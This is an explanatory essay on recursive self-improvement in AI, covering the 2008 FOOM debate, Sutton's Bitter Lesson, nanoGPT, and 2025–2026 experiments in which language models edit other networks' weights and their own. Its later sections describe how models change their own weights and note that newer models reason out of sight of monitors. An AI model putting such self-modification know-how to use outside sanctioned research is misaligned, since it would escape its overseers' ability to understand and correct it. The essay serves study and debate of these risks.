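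Language models make the complaint look less decisive than it did in 2008. A language model receives text as arbitrary numbers that stand for words and parts of words. If someone renumbered them consistently before training, the model could learn just as well. Yet models trained on text alone learned to answer questions, explain jokes and write programs. So a system can get much useful knowledge from the relations among symbols, provided that it has enough of them. Cyc has one short rule saying that happy people smile, while a language model has been trained on a vast number of passages in which people smile or deliberately don't.

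Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would not grow into a general intelligence and that typing in statements was a poor way to give a machine knowledge of the world. His claim that "You can't get knowledge into a computer that way" was too strong, since Cyc does answer some useful questions. Hanson was right that answering questions was a promising ability to start with, and Lenat was right that a capable machine has to know an enormous amount. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but the builders of language models instead used ordinary text and a great deal of computing power. Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered that route in 1987 and put "If only our neural net were big enough" on a list of researchers' wishes for an easy way out.

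## The case for learning from data at scale

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things and learns from the rewards that follow. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use increasing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise by a large margin. If he is right, a machine can become very intelligent without understanding its own design.

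### Why general methods keep winning

Sutton thinks most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, which would make adding expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing power gets exponentially cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

Suppose expert knowledge lets a chess program play as well as a simpler program with ten times the computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the simpler program will reach that level in about five years. The expert program gets the faster computers too, so in principle it could keep its lead. Sutton argues that in practice it doesn't, because researchers who work on expert knowledge have less time for general methods, and because the knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it worse at using extra computation.

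He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

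Sutton chose these fields himself, and the winning programs used some human insight. He grants that vision networks have convolution built in, which applies the same small detector at every point in an image. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to count against Cyc and much of Yudkowsky's design. That design, with its five planned levels and special sense for code, is a good example of what Sutton calls building in "how we think we think". He believes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is, and that people should build in only the methods for finding and storing that complexity.

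A network can improve this way for years without any information about the program that trains it. But Sutton's argument doesn't rule out self-improvement. People still invent most learning methods through insight and experiment, and applying his advice to that work would mean letting machines search for better methods.

### Whether language models are an example

Sutton doubts that language models are an example of his lesson, though they look like the best one yet. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

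His main complaint is that a language model has no goal. It learns to predict what a person would write next, and he doesn't count that as a goal because the predictions don't change anything in the world. When the model is in use, it gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. A reinforcement learning system can keep testing what it has learned against the rewards it receives.

Patel thought human text could be the starting point, because a model that has learned from people will get some problems right at first, and training by reward can build on those successes. He pointed out that models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He agreed that starting with human knowledge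 need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice researchers always get locked into it and then lose to those with more scalable methods.

They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

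Earlier that year, Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, had made a similar forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They expected agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". The article also mentions DeepSeek-R1, a language model that became much better at complex reasoning through reinforcement learning with a simple reward.

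In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his co-founder, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator and a machine has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK, would let an agent set its own subproblems and learn a skill for solving each. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026) reports Sutton as saying that he can't build it yet and that artificial general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

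Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thinks scaling up is no longer enough. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

So far the mixture that Patel described has worked better than Sutton's history suggests. Companies train a model on human text and then reward it for correct answers and working programs, which gives it something much more like a goal. Sutton's stronger point is that a model, unlike a squirrel, usually stops learning from experience once it is in use. Its weights stay fixed, so it keeps nothing from solving a problem unless the scaffold saves a note or someone trains the model again.

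### The training program and the weights

Two parts of a neural network might be called its code, and they differ greatly in size. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote an open program called nanoGPT that trains language models with the same design as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. One file defines the network and another trains it, each about 300 lines long. An experienced programmer can read both in an afternoon.

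The training file repeats a short series of steps:

1. Take a batch of passages from the training text.
2. Run them through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
3. Measure the error. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the error is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is small.
4. Calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect the average error.
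5. Adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

The size of the network depends on a few settings. Let *L* be the number of layers and *d* the width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can read 1,024 of them at a time. The number of weights is then roughly

12*Ld*² + (50,257 + 1,024)*d*

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives about 124 million weights. The largest has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives about 1.56 billion. Someone can go from the smallest to the largest by changing a few numbers in the settings, without making the program longer.

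The 600 lines rely on PyTorch, a much larger library for building networks, and on roughly nine billion tokens of web text. Companies need much more code to train a large model on thousands of chips. But all of this is ordinary software and data that people can read, and only the weights are opaque.

The word "whale" doesn't appear in nanoGPT's code, so making the model class whales as fish would require changing the training text or the weights. The code does include the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, which someone could change to try to make the network learn faster.

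In the earlier notation, the weights are θ and the training program is most of φ, so recursive self-improvement has to change the readable part. Neither a language model nor a human engineer can tell from the program's text alone how a change will affect what the network learns, so both have to run experiments.

### What a change costs to test

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists architectures, training methods, data and scaffolds among the things that could make AI much more capable on existing hardware. Faster low-level code is another. None of these requires adjusting weights by hand, but some take much longer to test than others.

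| What changes | Example | What a test involves |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level code | Reorder a calculation so that the chip reads its memory less often | Run both versions on the same input and compare speed and output |
| Scaffold | Add a routine that checks each answer | Run the model on a set of tasks, without new training |
| Optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments | Adjust a whole table of weights together | Train a new network, often several times, because the best settings change too |
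| Architecture | Connect the layers differently | Train a new network, then a larger one to see whether the gain lasts |
| Data | Use more code and fewer duplicate pages | Train a new network and give it separate tests, because errors on different texts are hard to compare |

Testing a change to low-level code can take minutes, but if a change requires new training, the computing time depends mostly on the size of the network. The nanoGPT code can train a toy model that imitates Shakespeare in about three minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip. Its 124-million-weight model takes about four days on eight A100s, or 768 chip-hours. Meta used about 184,000 chip-hours to train Llama-2 7B, about 240 times as many. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small networks first and hope that the results hold for large ones.

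A public contest that grew out of nanoGPT shows how much people can gain this way. Keller Jordan and other programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed error on eight newer chips as fast as possible. The first program took 45 minutes. By early 2025 the record was under three minutes, thanks to a new optimizer called Muon, changes to the architecture and faster low-level code. The speedup may be smaller on a large network, but some of the ideas carry over. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train a model with about a trillion weights.

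The contestants made these gains by editing readable code and measuring the result, without interpreting any weights. So the Alignment Forum entry's claim that self-improvement is harder for neural networks is too broad. Changing a network's design is about as easy as changing any other program, and the hard part is the retraining that usually has to follow.

### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

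The rise of neural networks has since provided evidence on several matters that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post, scores each of their predictions by whose view would have made later events less surprising. "FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in an AI's abilities, over weeks or hours.

Hanson was most clearly right about computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The reviewer considers this a good description of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Its main techniques already existed, but its makers ran them on graphics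 chips, which let them train a much bigger network. By the reviewer's figures, the computation in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold from 2012 to 2020, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44.

Several commenters objected. One thought that sending the papers that describe modern language models back to 2008 would have helped researchers more than sending modern chips, because they would have needed many years to figure out what to do with the chips. Another pointed out that only training needs huge computers and that a finished language model can run on a laptop. The reviewer replied that the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker and can't keep learning there.

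The first objection is fair, since algorithms mattered a lot, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's forecast that computing power would matter so little. His guess about the desktop is harder to judge, because nobody has shown that such a program is impossible. But that guess is about what a perfect designer might achieve, and the people who built capable systems did so by using far more computation.

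Hanson was also largely right about shared designs. In 2008 every project that aimed at general intelligence had its own architecture, and Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within the project that made them. Hanson predicted that AI developers would settle on a few standard designs, as has happened with other technologies, and that improvements would then spread between projects. Most of the field has since adopted one architecture, the transformer, which works for text, images and speech, so an improvement to it can help with all three.

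One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky. In the commenter's reading, the relevant "source code" of a modern AI is its weights, and an adjustment that makes one network reason better is useless to another. This objection is strong if self-improvement means changing weights, but much weaker if it means changing the training program, because a better optimizer is easy to copy. A company that finds one may not keep its lead for long.

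The sharpest disagreement in the comments was about whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. Yudkowsky had argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts and have thoughts "written in a different language". The reviewer sided with Hanson here, because researchers routinely reuse parts of trained networks and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Critics replied that averaging works only for networks that share a starting point and their early training, and that companies train most new language models from scratch. Defenders cited cheaper methods. Researchers have connected a vision network to a language model with a single linear mapping, and hobbyists have trained small models on GPT-4's output. On balance, people can use one network to train another fairly easily, but nobody can copy a chosen piece of knowledge between them the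 way a programmer copies a function.

The reviewer found two other questions too unclear to score. One was whether an AI needs the knowledge that people have built up, as Hanson thought, or whether the right architecture could do without most of it, as Yudkowsky thought. Go programs support Yudkowsky's view, but language models, which train on a large share of everything people have written, support Hanson's. The other was whether simple architectures would be general. Yudkowsky has since said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for in the debate, but the reviewer searched the debate's text and couldn't find a clear prediction that simple architectures would be general. Yudkowsky did predict that progress would come from a handful of deep insights, and on that question the reviewer preferred Hanson's forecast of many small ones.

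The reviewer gave Hanson a slight lead overall, but a commenter's division of the credit seems closer to the truth. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly right to expect very general architectures and an early arrival of AI, and Hanson was clearly right about computing power, capital and large projects that sell to the world. The seed AI plan needed Yudkowsky to be right about those last points too, because it expected a small team with modest computers to build the AI.

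### Yudkowsky's later view of neural networks

In October 2017 the company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without seeing any human games. It has one neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network suggested. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than any human player.

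Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program did without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. He was also struck that in about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any person. His case for sudden gains had rested mostly on self-improvement, but he took Go as a sign that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

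AlphaGo Zero had a feedback loop, since each gain in skill gave it better games to learn from. But it improved only at Go, not at designing learning programs. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much accumulated knowledge. Go is also an unusually favorable case, because the rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. By contrast, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole map, began by imitating human games.

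Language models changed Yudkowsky's expectations further. He has said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to begin generalizing, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. He could now imagine people scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, which might come later. This is a large change from 2002, when he thought that no amount of a generic method would replace a mind's specialized parts.

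Yudkowsky still doesn't like neural networks. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes modern AI as something people grow. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, has the heading "Grown, Not Crafted". Another page there, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, compares language models with Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence the effect of changing it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that research on language models has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they say they didn't calculate the figure.

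They also distinguish between levels of understanding. A person can know the laws of physics and still not understand how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds. Similarly, someone can know everything about how training adjusts a network's weights and still not know why the network gave a strange answer. So a complete understanding of nanoGPT's 600 lines of code would not explain the model the code produces.

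Such a system might still be able to redesign itself. Soares argued in 2022 that the important conclusion from recursive self-improvement was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would quickly improve far beyond human ability by whatever route was open to it, not that people should expect a seed AI. A language model might do this by improving the program used to train its successor. But unless it can read weights better than its makers can, it will know as little as they do about what is inside that successor.

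## Can a neural network read and rewrite its own weights?

Until recently most researchers would have said no. In *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*, Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) describe a traditional view of weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization" that are hard to interpret or manipulate. In November 2026 several groups reported that language models had edited the weights of neural networks, sometimes their own, and that some of the edited networks had become several times better at mathematics. How far this refutes the old view depends on how the models found their edits.

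### Why weights are hard to edit

Training does not make a network store each thing it learns in a separate place. The network spreads a feature, such as being a mammal, over many weights, and each weight helps represent many features.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and each animal produces a pattern of activity across both. Whales produce (0.8, 0.6), bats (0.8, −0.6) and horses (1, 0). The network multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the animal as a mammal if the total is above 0.7. With weights of 1.25 and 0, it classifies all three as mammals.

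Now someone wants the network to stop classing whales as mammals. The smallest change that brings the whale's total to zero is to subtract 0.8 from one weight and 0.6 from the other. But this also lowers the totals for bats and horses, and the network stops classing horses as mammals too. A more careful editor can find weights that leave the bat's total unchanged, but horses are still misclassified.

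| Animal | Total with original weights (1.25, 0) | After the smallest edit (0.45, −0.6) | After an edit that protects bats (0.625, −0.833) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bat | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Horse | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.625 |

With two weights, an editor can choose two of these totals, and those choices determine the third. Real layers have thousands of units, which makes this problem much smaller. In a layer with 4,096 units, two patterns picked at random typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%. But such small overlaps also let a network represent far more features than it has units, as Anthropic researchers showed with small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). An edit to one feature can then slightly disturb many others.

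Weights also have nothing like variable names. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes where the weights are stored but not what the network computes. So neither a weight's value nor its position reveals much without the weights around it. Yudkowsky's codic modality would have had far more information to work with, because code that people write contains many hints about its purpose.

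### What happens after many edits

Researchers have had the most practice at editing single facts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, would make a model treat whales as fish in three steps:

1. Choose a layer that matters for facts of this kind. The researchers found such layers by garbling the model's input and then restoring the normal activity of one layer at a time, to see which one brought the right answer back.
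2. Record the pattern *k* that the layer receives when the model reads "whale", and use gradient descent (the small error-reducing adjustments that ordinary training makes) to find an output *v* that would lead the model to answer "fish".
3. Change the layer's table of weights, *W*, so that *Wk* = *v*, while disturbing its output for other patterns as little as possible on average.

The last step is the same calculation as in the whale example, on a much larger scale. People pick the fact and the layer, and gradient descent finds *v*, so the model does not control the edit.

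A single edit often fails to carry over to its consequences, as when a model edited to treat a cobra as a dog mostly didn't conclude that it barks. A long series of edits does more general harm. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in 2024 that as they edited one fact after another in a model, it gradually became harder to edit, lost earlier edits, and got worse at unrelated tasks. With ROME, the decline was slow at first and then abrupt.

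AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by taking a large sample of facts that should stay the same, working out which changes to the weights would leave the outputs for those facts unchanged, and allowing only those changes. This works much better over long series of edits, but it can't protect anything the sample doesn't represent.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that published success rates for many editing methods were far too high. Earlier tests had fed the edited model the correct answer one token at a time, so it only ever had to predict the next token. Without this help, success on single edits was 38.5% instead of the reported 96.8%, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. Newer methods such as FisherEdit avoid some of this damage. But a thousand facts is very little compared with what a model learns in training, and replacing one answer with another doesn't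 make a model more capable.

### Networks built to change their own weights

In 1993, ten years before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber proposed a network that could change itself. His self-referential weight matrix has extra inputs that carry the values of its own weights and extra outputs that change them. In principle it can learn to alter any of its weights, including the ones that control these changes.

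In 2022 Irie, Schlag, Csordás and Schmidhuber published a version that runs efficiently on modern hardware. At each step the matrix *W* receives an input and produces four things. One is its answer. The others are a pattern *k*, which picks out what to change, a pattern *q*, which determines the new content, and a number *β* between 0 and 1, which sets how strong the change is. Leaving out some scaling, the update is

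*W* ← *W* + *β*(*Wq* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ

If *k* has length 1, the matrix's output for *k* moves a fraction *β* of the way from *Wk* to *Wq*. ROME makes the same type of change, but here the network itself computes what to change and the replacement. The matrix that computes each update is also the one being updated, so each update can affect how the matrix computes the next.

The new version did well at recognizing new kinds of images from a few labeled examples and at playing several video games. But gradient descent had first trained the starting values of *W* on many such tasks, and with random starting values the updates would have been useless. People also set the form of the update in advance. The changes to *W* were temporary, since the matrix began each new task from the same trained values.

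*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, describes a model that writes its own training text. The model reads a passage and writes, for example, a list of things that follow from it. Ordinary fine-tuning on this text changes the model's weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers rewarded the model for writing texts that led to better answers. After two rounds of this training, a model with seven billion weights answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages alone. Fine-tuning on text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, led to 46.3%.

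In another experiment, on visual puzzles, the model also chose settings such as the learning rate. It solved 72.5% of a small set of puzzles, compared with 20% before it had practiced making such choices. The model had therefore become better at improving itself, which most self-training systems don't do. But people supplied the questions, the reward and the training procedure, and gradient descent made every change to the weights. The model chose what to study without needing to know where in its weights the new information would be stored. It also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

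*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, is partly an attempt to reduce such forgetting. It treats a network as a set of learning processes inside one another, each running at its own speed. In Hope, the network they built on this idea, some parts change with nearly every token and others much more rarely, so new material doesn't immediately overwrite old. Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer of similar size. It also generates some of the values that guide its own updates and determines how its fast parts change as it reads, but gradient descent sets the starting point, and people choose the number of speeds and what counts as an error.

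*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes many other methods that update a network while it is in use. Some adjust a small set of added weights, and others adjust all of the network's weights. The correct answers are often unavailable at that stage, so a common method is to change the weights to make the network more confident about the inputs it is getting. People choose this goal, and it is risky because a network can become more confident in a wrong answer.

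### Language models that edit other networks

These methods let a network influence its weights without working out what the weights do. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to say what the networks did, repair them, or write new ones, without any training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one case in which Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network for the video game Breakout in a single reply, without tools. The network scored 517, while a trained network of the same design scored 25.

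In the most discussed result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The small model in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) tended to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and on 93% of the problems it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. Inside the model, each token has a list of 1,024 numbers that every layer adds to, and when the model is looping, the list shifts in a consistent direction. Astra edited two layers so that what they add points the other way. After the edit, only 33% of answers hit the limit. The model's score on an instruction-following test also rose from 21% to 62%, because it had been looping there too.

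So the edit removed something that was hiding the model's ability, without adding new ability. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra made no meaningful improvement in mathematics. Barry also noticed that Astra had spent about 8 hours choosing which weights to change and by how much, which is a standard type of optimization problem. A conventional solver did this in a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. But Barry started from Astra's diagnosis, which was the harder part to automate.

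Critics thought the announcement made the work sound more mysterious than it was. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the announcement conflates different techniques. Astra read raw numbers only in much smaller networks, and for Qwen it wrote Python programs to analyze the model. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a smart human researcher could do all of it. For example, three lines of code show which squares of a game's screen a network's first layer responds to, and the picture often reveals which game it is. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that some of the experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers.

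These are fair corrections to the word "natively", which Takehi and colleagues used often, but they matter less for self-improvement. A machine that can examine and change a network as well as a skilled researcher can, using the same programs, would be very useful for improving AI, whether or not it can take in seven billion numbers at once.

Replications suggest that reading weights unaided is the weaker skill. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran ten experiments with Anthropic's Claude and wrote the grading rules in advance. In a simulated task where a car has to get up a hill, Claude's edit took a network from never succeeding to always succeeding. But when asked what small text models had been trained on, Claude gave the language as "English" in all 15 runs, which looks like a default guess. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026),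 a model that could run neither code nor the network seemed to rely on "local arithmetic plus priors". That paper warns that search alone, without any understanding, can find an edit that raises a score.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) show the limits of this skill most clearly, in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave Astra 1,461 problems about networks small enough that size couldn't explain a failure. Astra could write programs to analyze the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but not train anything. It solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 in which the weights and the instructions alone determine the answer. It solved 69% (514 of 742) of those that depended on how a network would treat real data Astra hadn't seen, such as photographs of pets. The difference was much larger for repairs, where Astra solved all 59 problems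 of the first kind but 25 of 79 of the second.

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved networks that had learned their weights from data. In the cases the researchers analyzed, Astra had relied on assumptions it didn't check, such as treating a network as linear when it wasn't. The researchers had made many of the problems harder until Astra began to fail, so the overall score is a poor guide to its performance on typical problems. The contrast between the two kinds of problem is more informative, because Astra could work out exactly what a set of numbers computes but often couldn't tell what training had made them useful for. This limit may not last, because Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

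Editing can also make a network perform a new task. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), leading models edited weaker ones to perform tasks illustrated by sixteen examples. The edits they completed worked about as well as fine-tuning, partly because the editing models drew on information about the tasks that wasn't in the examples. On a larger, seven-billion-weight model, six completed edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for a common lightweight form of fine-tuning. The larger model needed bigger edits, though, and only the large edits damaged it. The paper's summary is that the approach adds "legibility, not accuracy". A person can read what the edit does, which is rarely possible after fine-tuning.

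### Language models that edit themselves

In all these cases one network worked on another. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights a copy of its own weights to improve. In each session it could run up to 200 pieces of code on the weights. It could also run the network up to 20 times, either to answer practice problems with and without an edit or to record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The software blocked all training.

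A session began with a report on how the model was failing. In one of them, about 80% of its answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of the answers it finished were right. The model then worked as follows:

1. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, and edited a late layer, where they differed most.
2. Tests showed that these edits made it worse, so it dropped them.
3. It moved to an early layer, calculated the average difference between 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and weakened what the layer writes in that direction by 5%.
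4. It tested this edit three times, did better each time, and submitted it.

On 490 new problems, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but real gain. The best edit, from a later session, raised accuracy by 6.6 points. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. The setting affects how fast those layers forget earlier text, and faster forgetting may help the model break out of a loop. As with Astra's edit of the smaller Qwen, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

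Fan and colleagues say that accuracy only rose over eight consecutive sessions. But every session started from the original weights, the model withdrew its edits in five of them, and each edit it submitted replaced the one before, so the best edit didn't build on the others. The copy that made the edits also kept its original weights throughout, so no improved version of the model edited itself.

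In another test, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with strong noise. The damaged copy solved nothing. The undamaged model, which could examine only the damaged copy, found a value in one table that was 1,397 times as large as the table's typical value. The highest such ratio in any other table it compared was 162. It reduced the extreme values in that table and 19 others. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The copy also regained most of its ability to answer questions about images, although the model had tested its repair only on text.

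This is good fault-finding, but it required little understanding of what the weights do, because a value that far out of line would look suspicious in any table of numbers. When the researchers applied only the model's change to the damaged table, accuracy reached 55.0%, so its changes to the 19 healthy tables had done considerable harm.

Smaller versions of Qwen did much worse with the same tools. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion version differed mainly in running sensible experiments and acting on the results, which are general skills. If that explains its success, models that are better at research should also be better at editing their own weights.

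In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a network edit its own weights, starting with the small Qwen model that Astra had repaired. The model saw a list of its tables of weights, chose one or two, read some of the values and proposed a change from a menu, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed program kept the change if the model then solved more practice problems, and the changed model proposed the next edit.

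Runs that the researchers had picked in advance raised accuracy by an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 7.7 points on MATH-500. In the best of many runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. Among these best runs, one model improved greatly after changing just 16 numbers.

The model also showed very little understanding of its edits. In one case, it was given −1.979 as the average of some weights, and its explanation was that someone had multiplied another set by that number by mistake. Its edit multiplied that set by −1.979 again, which would not undo such a mistake, but the edit happened to be one of the best in the study. When the list showed the tables in order, 62% of the model's edits went to the first layer. Its explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from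 an answer to a practice problem.

Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that made random changes. With the same number of tries, random search reached 32.8% on GSM8K, compared with 31.9% for the model. On MATH-500 the model did better, reaching 17.3%, while random search found no improvement until it had about 70% more tries. They didn't run random search with the ordered list, which gave the model its highest scores, so the model's advantage may be larger than these results show. A version in which the original, unedited model proposed all the changes did about as well on average, so letting the edited model propose later changes brought no clear benefit.

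### What a model can report about itself

A language model that edits itself in this way has no special access to its own weights. It opens files and runs tests, as it would for any other network of the same design. If it could also identify how it had arrived at an answer, it could narrow its search for a fault.

Models often describe their own workings wrongly. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When they asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people and the method it used from practice.

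Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* summarizes *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) as evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. The researchers found the pattern of activity for a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. It often detected the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it wasn't just relying on its own output.

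A rate of one in five is too low to guide repairs. These reports also describe the network's activity, which changes with every token, rather than its weights. An ordinary network would need something more to report on its weights, because it has no input that carries their values. Schmidhuber's 1993 design included such inputs for this reason.

### How much researchers can explain

Interpretability researchers can record and alter everything inside a network, and they have made progress. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. The original version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar patterns of activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate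 steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

But two leading groups have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to break a network into understandable components and describe how they interact, but it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

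One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to detect bad behavior and to find out what reasoning led a model to do something harmful. Another reason is that the team has found it hard to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this for monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

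This makes it less likely that a trained network can be turned into something as readable as source code. Useful edits may still be possible, because an editor may need to understand only one thing about a network. The 27-billion-weight Qwen found a single direction that separated finished from unfinished answers, and that was enough for a small improvement. The tools also mostly show what a network is representing as it runs, so an editor still has to work out which weights to change, and then has the problem of the horses and bats.

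### Improving a network without understanding it

A network may not need to understand its weights to improve them, because trial and measurement can improve things that nobody understands, as evolution and training have both done. Random search did as well as the small Qwen on word problems. One of Astra's two published edits of that model, which set 256 columns of a table to zero, also scored no better than the best single random change that Ling and colleagues found.

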